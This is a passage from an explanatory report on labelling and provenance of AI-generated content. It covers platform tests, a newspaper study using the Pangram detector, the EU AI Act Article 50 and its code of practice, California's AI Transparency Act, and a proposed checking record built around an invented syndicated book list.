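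### Whether platforms keep and show labels

An image or video can carry a signed record of where it came from, but the record often disappears when somebody posts the file. Platforms usually make their own smaller copy of an upload and may leave the record out.

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a larger test the same month. It had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos, and platforms labelled about 30% of them.

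Both tests predate the new legal duties, so platforms may do better now. But in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools*, Gonzalez (2026) reported a gap in compliance about two weeks after the California law's first duties began.

### Undisclosed AI text in American newspapers

Newspapers rarely tell readers about AI text either. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, dated June to September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

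The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven authors disclosed using AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy matters especially. The researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles. It flagged roughly 17,000. Local news may be harder to judge than opinion pieces in national newspapers, but the error rate would have to be far higher to explain that many flags. The "mixed" label is harder to interpret because the detector cannot show what part AI played in the writing.

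Flagged articles were also less accurate. The researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram flagged as AI-generated and 100 that it considered human-written. They found at least one invented or wrong claim in 41 of the flagged articles and five of the others. AI may not have caused all the extra errors, since a newspaper that publishes unedited AI text may also check its other articles less carefully.

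AI use was much more common at small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The rate at newspapers owned by Hearst, the parent company of King Features, was under 1%. A reader who judged "Heat Index" by Hearst's record would have trusted it too much.

### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives the makers and users of generative AI separate duties, and California has its own law.

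| Duty | Who must act | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Providers of generative AI systems | From 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Images, video, audio and text, except where AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the material |
| EU labelling duty | Deployers using AI professionally | From 2 August 2026 | Deep fakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest |
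| California's disclosure duty | Makers of generative AI systems open to the public | From 2 August 2026, extended to smaller systems on 30 September | Images, video and audio |
| California's platform duty | Large online platforms | From 1 January 2027 | Standard provenance data attached to content |

The EU's marks are for machines to read and its labels are for people, so a deployer cannot rely on a hidden mark to tell readers that it used AI.

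A deployer does not have to label text that a person has reviewed or an editor has exercised control over, as long as somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission (2026) interprets this exception strictly in guidelines adopted on 20 July. The review must at least include checking the facts, so a spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. If AI substantially changes the text after an editor has signed it off, the exception no longer applies. The person or organisation responsible should also publish contact details where readers can easily find them.

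The exception is a sensible trade-off for readers, because someone who has followed bad advice on beans gets more help from the address of the editor responsible than from an "AI" label. But the code does not require publishers to document their review of each article, so an authority investigating the advice might find a good general policy but no evidence that anyone followed it for that article.

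The duty to label is also hard to apply to syndicated pages. According to the Commission, a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement without controlling how the agency uses AI, or if it only passes on other people's AI content. If "Heat Index" had appeared in Europe, King Features could have argued that it had forbidden AI, and the newspapers could have argued that they had printed finished pages. The duty would then have fallen on the freelance writer, who had hidden his use of AI from the company that hired him. It is also uncertain whether a summer reading list concerns a matter of public interest, although an article on food safety clearly would.

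Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses the lower figure is the limit. If a freelancer counts as a small business and earns €30,000 a year, the maximum fine is €900.

Under the guidelines, some AI text falls outside the labelling duty, such as a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A summary of news alerts on one person's phone, like Apple's false headline about Luigi Mangione, would probably fall outside it for the same reason. The software provider would still have to mark the summary in machine-readable form.

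Companies can show that they comply by following the code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission has since judged it adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. For images, audio and video, signatories normally use both signed data and a watermark. The signed data must include a time-stamp if the system has access to the time. The code only encourages signatories to add the names of the AI system and its provider, so a file can comply even if its record does not name the company whose model made it. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, interprets this encouragement as referring to C2PA's format and the companion identity standard.

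### What California requires

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it twice. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that the first amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), AI companies had to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio clip, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool.

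At first the law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Its second amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold and took effect immediately, on 30 September 2026. It also rewrote the rules on detection and narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes.

The platform duty addresses the weakness that the 2025 tests exposed. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must detect standard provenance data and show it to users, and must not strip it out (CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises the bill). The EU's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks.

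California's disclosure duties do not cover text, as the National Law Review points out, so the state has no equivalent of the EU's exception for edited text. An AI-generated photograph of a beach in "Heat Index" would have needed a hidden disclosure, but the list of invented books would not.

### A record for the invented book list

The newspapers most needed to know whether anyone had looked up the books, and neither law would have given them that information. A short record at each hand-over could have. In the table below, the writer's entries describe what he actually did. The other entries show what King Features and a newspaper could have written if each had then checked the list.

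| Entry | From the writer to King Features | From King Features to the newspapers | From a newspaper to its readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Marco Buscaglia, freelance | Marco Buscaglia, for King Features | Marco Buscaglia, for King Features, an outside supplier |
| Tool | Chatbot, with its name and the date; it supplied the titles | Same entry | A chatbot suggested the original list |
| Sources checked | None | A library catalogue, for all 15 titles; ten were missing, and the editor replaced them with books from the catalogue | A library catalogue |
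| Checker | None | Name of the King Features editor, and the date | Names of that editor and of the newspaper's editor, who looked up two titles again |
| Contact for corrections | The writer's email address and telephone number | A named person who must also warn every other buyer | The newspaper's corrections desk |

The most useful entry is "None" in the first column. An editor who saw it would have known that nobody had checked the list, and could have found the problem in a few minutes. If the contract required newspapers to print the pages unchanged, King Features would have had to correct them or let the newspapers do so.

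The electronic file could include the full record, with the writer and editor each signing their own entries. Because a printed page cannot hold the full record, the newspaper would have to print the short version beside the list.

A false record would also pass. The writer could have entered "publishers' websites, all 15 titles" without checking any of them, then signed the entry. A busy editor at King Features might have copied the entry, signed it too and sent the supplement out. The newspaper's software would then have confirmed that both signatures were genuine, even though nobody had made the check. The newspaper would at least have a dated, signed false statement to use in a claim against King Features.

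A false entry is harder to pass off when the buyer can check it. King Features could require an ISBN, the number that identifies a published book, for every title. A chatbot can make up an ISBN as easily as a title, but an editor who searches for it will find a different book or none. For quotations, the record could include a phone number for each person quoted. An editor who called Mark Ellison would have learned that he had never spoken to the writer.

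An honest entry can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues describe a Calexico Chronicle article that Pangram classed as human writing, except for a quotation that looked AI-generated. The reporter had probably received the quotation that way, and a reporter in that position would honestly write "no AI".

### Privacy, trade secrets and access

Ellison would not want his telephone number printed under an article on national parks. Some authors have much more to lose, such as a journalist working under a repressive government who cannot safely sign a photograph. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the draft European code addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed data. It argued that people disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record, so companies would handle it inconsistently.

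Under the final code, companies should keep privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the signed data unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks to include it. In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and advises against processing information about a content's creator in order to mark the content. This protects authors, but the marks required by law can then show that AI made something without identifying anyone who must answer for it. Publishers can fill much of that gap without exposing individuals by naming an office that must handle complaints.

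The record in the table lets a vendor keep its system prompts from competitors and a syndicator keep its client list private. It includes the chatbot's name but not the vendor's instructions, and it names someone who must warn the other buyers but doesn't identify those buyers. Secrecy is a stronger objection for hiring software, where an applicant may need test results or scoring data that a competitor could copy.

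One answer is to give different people access to different parts of the record. Readers of "Heat Index" could see who published the list, whether AI was involved, who checked it and where to complain. The newspapers could also see the sources and telephone numbers, and a court or regulator could order the companies to produce prompts and logs. Getting such an order can be slow and uncertain, as the applicants suing Workday found.

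Similarly, the code already lets companies restrict watermark detection in free-form text to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, until the methods become more reliable. This is reasonable while a false result could damage an innocent writer's career. But a reader who has fallen ill would have to persuade one of these experts to run the test for her. Anyone with access can download a signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text, and keep it as evidence.

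Records can also be lost when the company that holds them closes. A signatory to the code that closes down must give regulators its detection tool, unless it provides a replacement, so that they can still identify old content. Syndicators have no such duty under the code, so a newspaper that might need to prove who checked a reading list should keep its own copy of the record.
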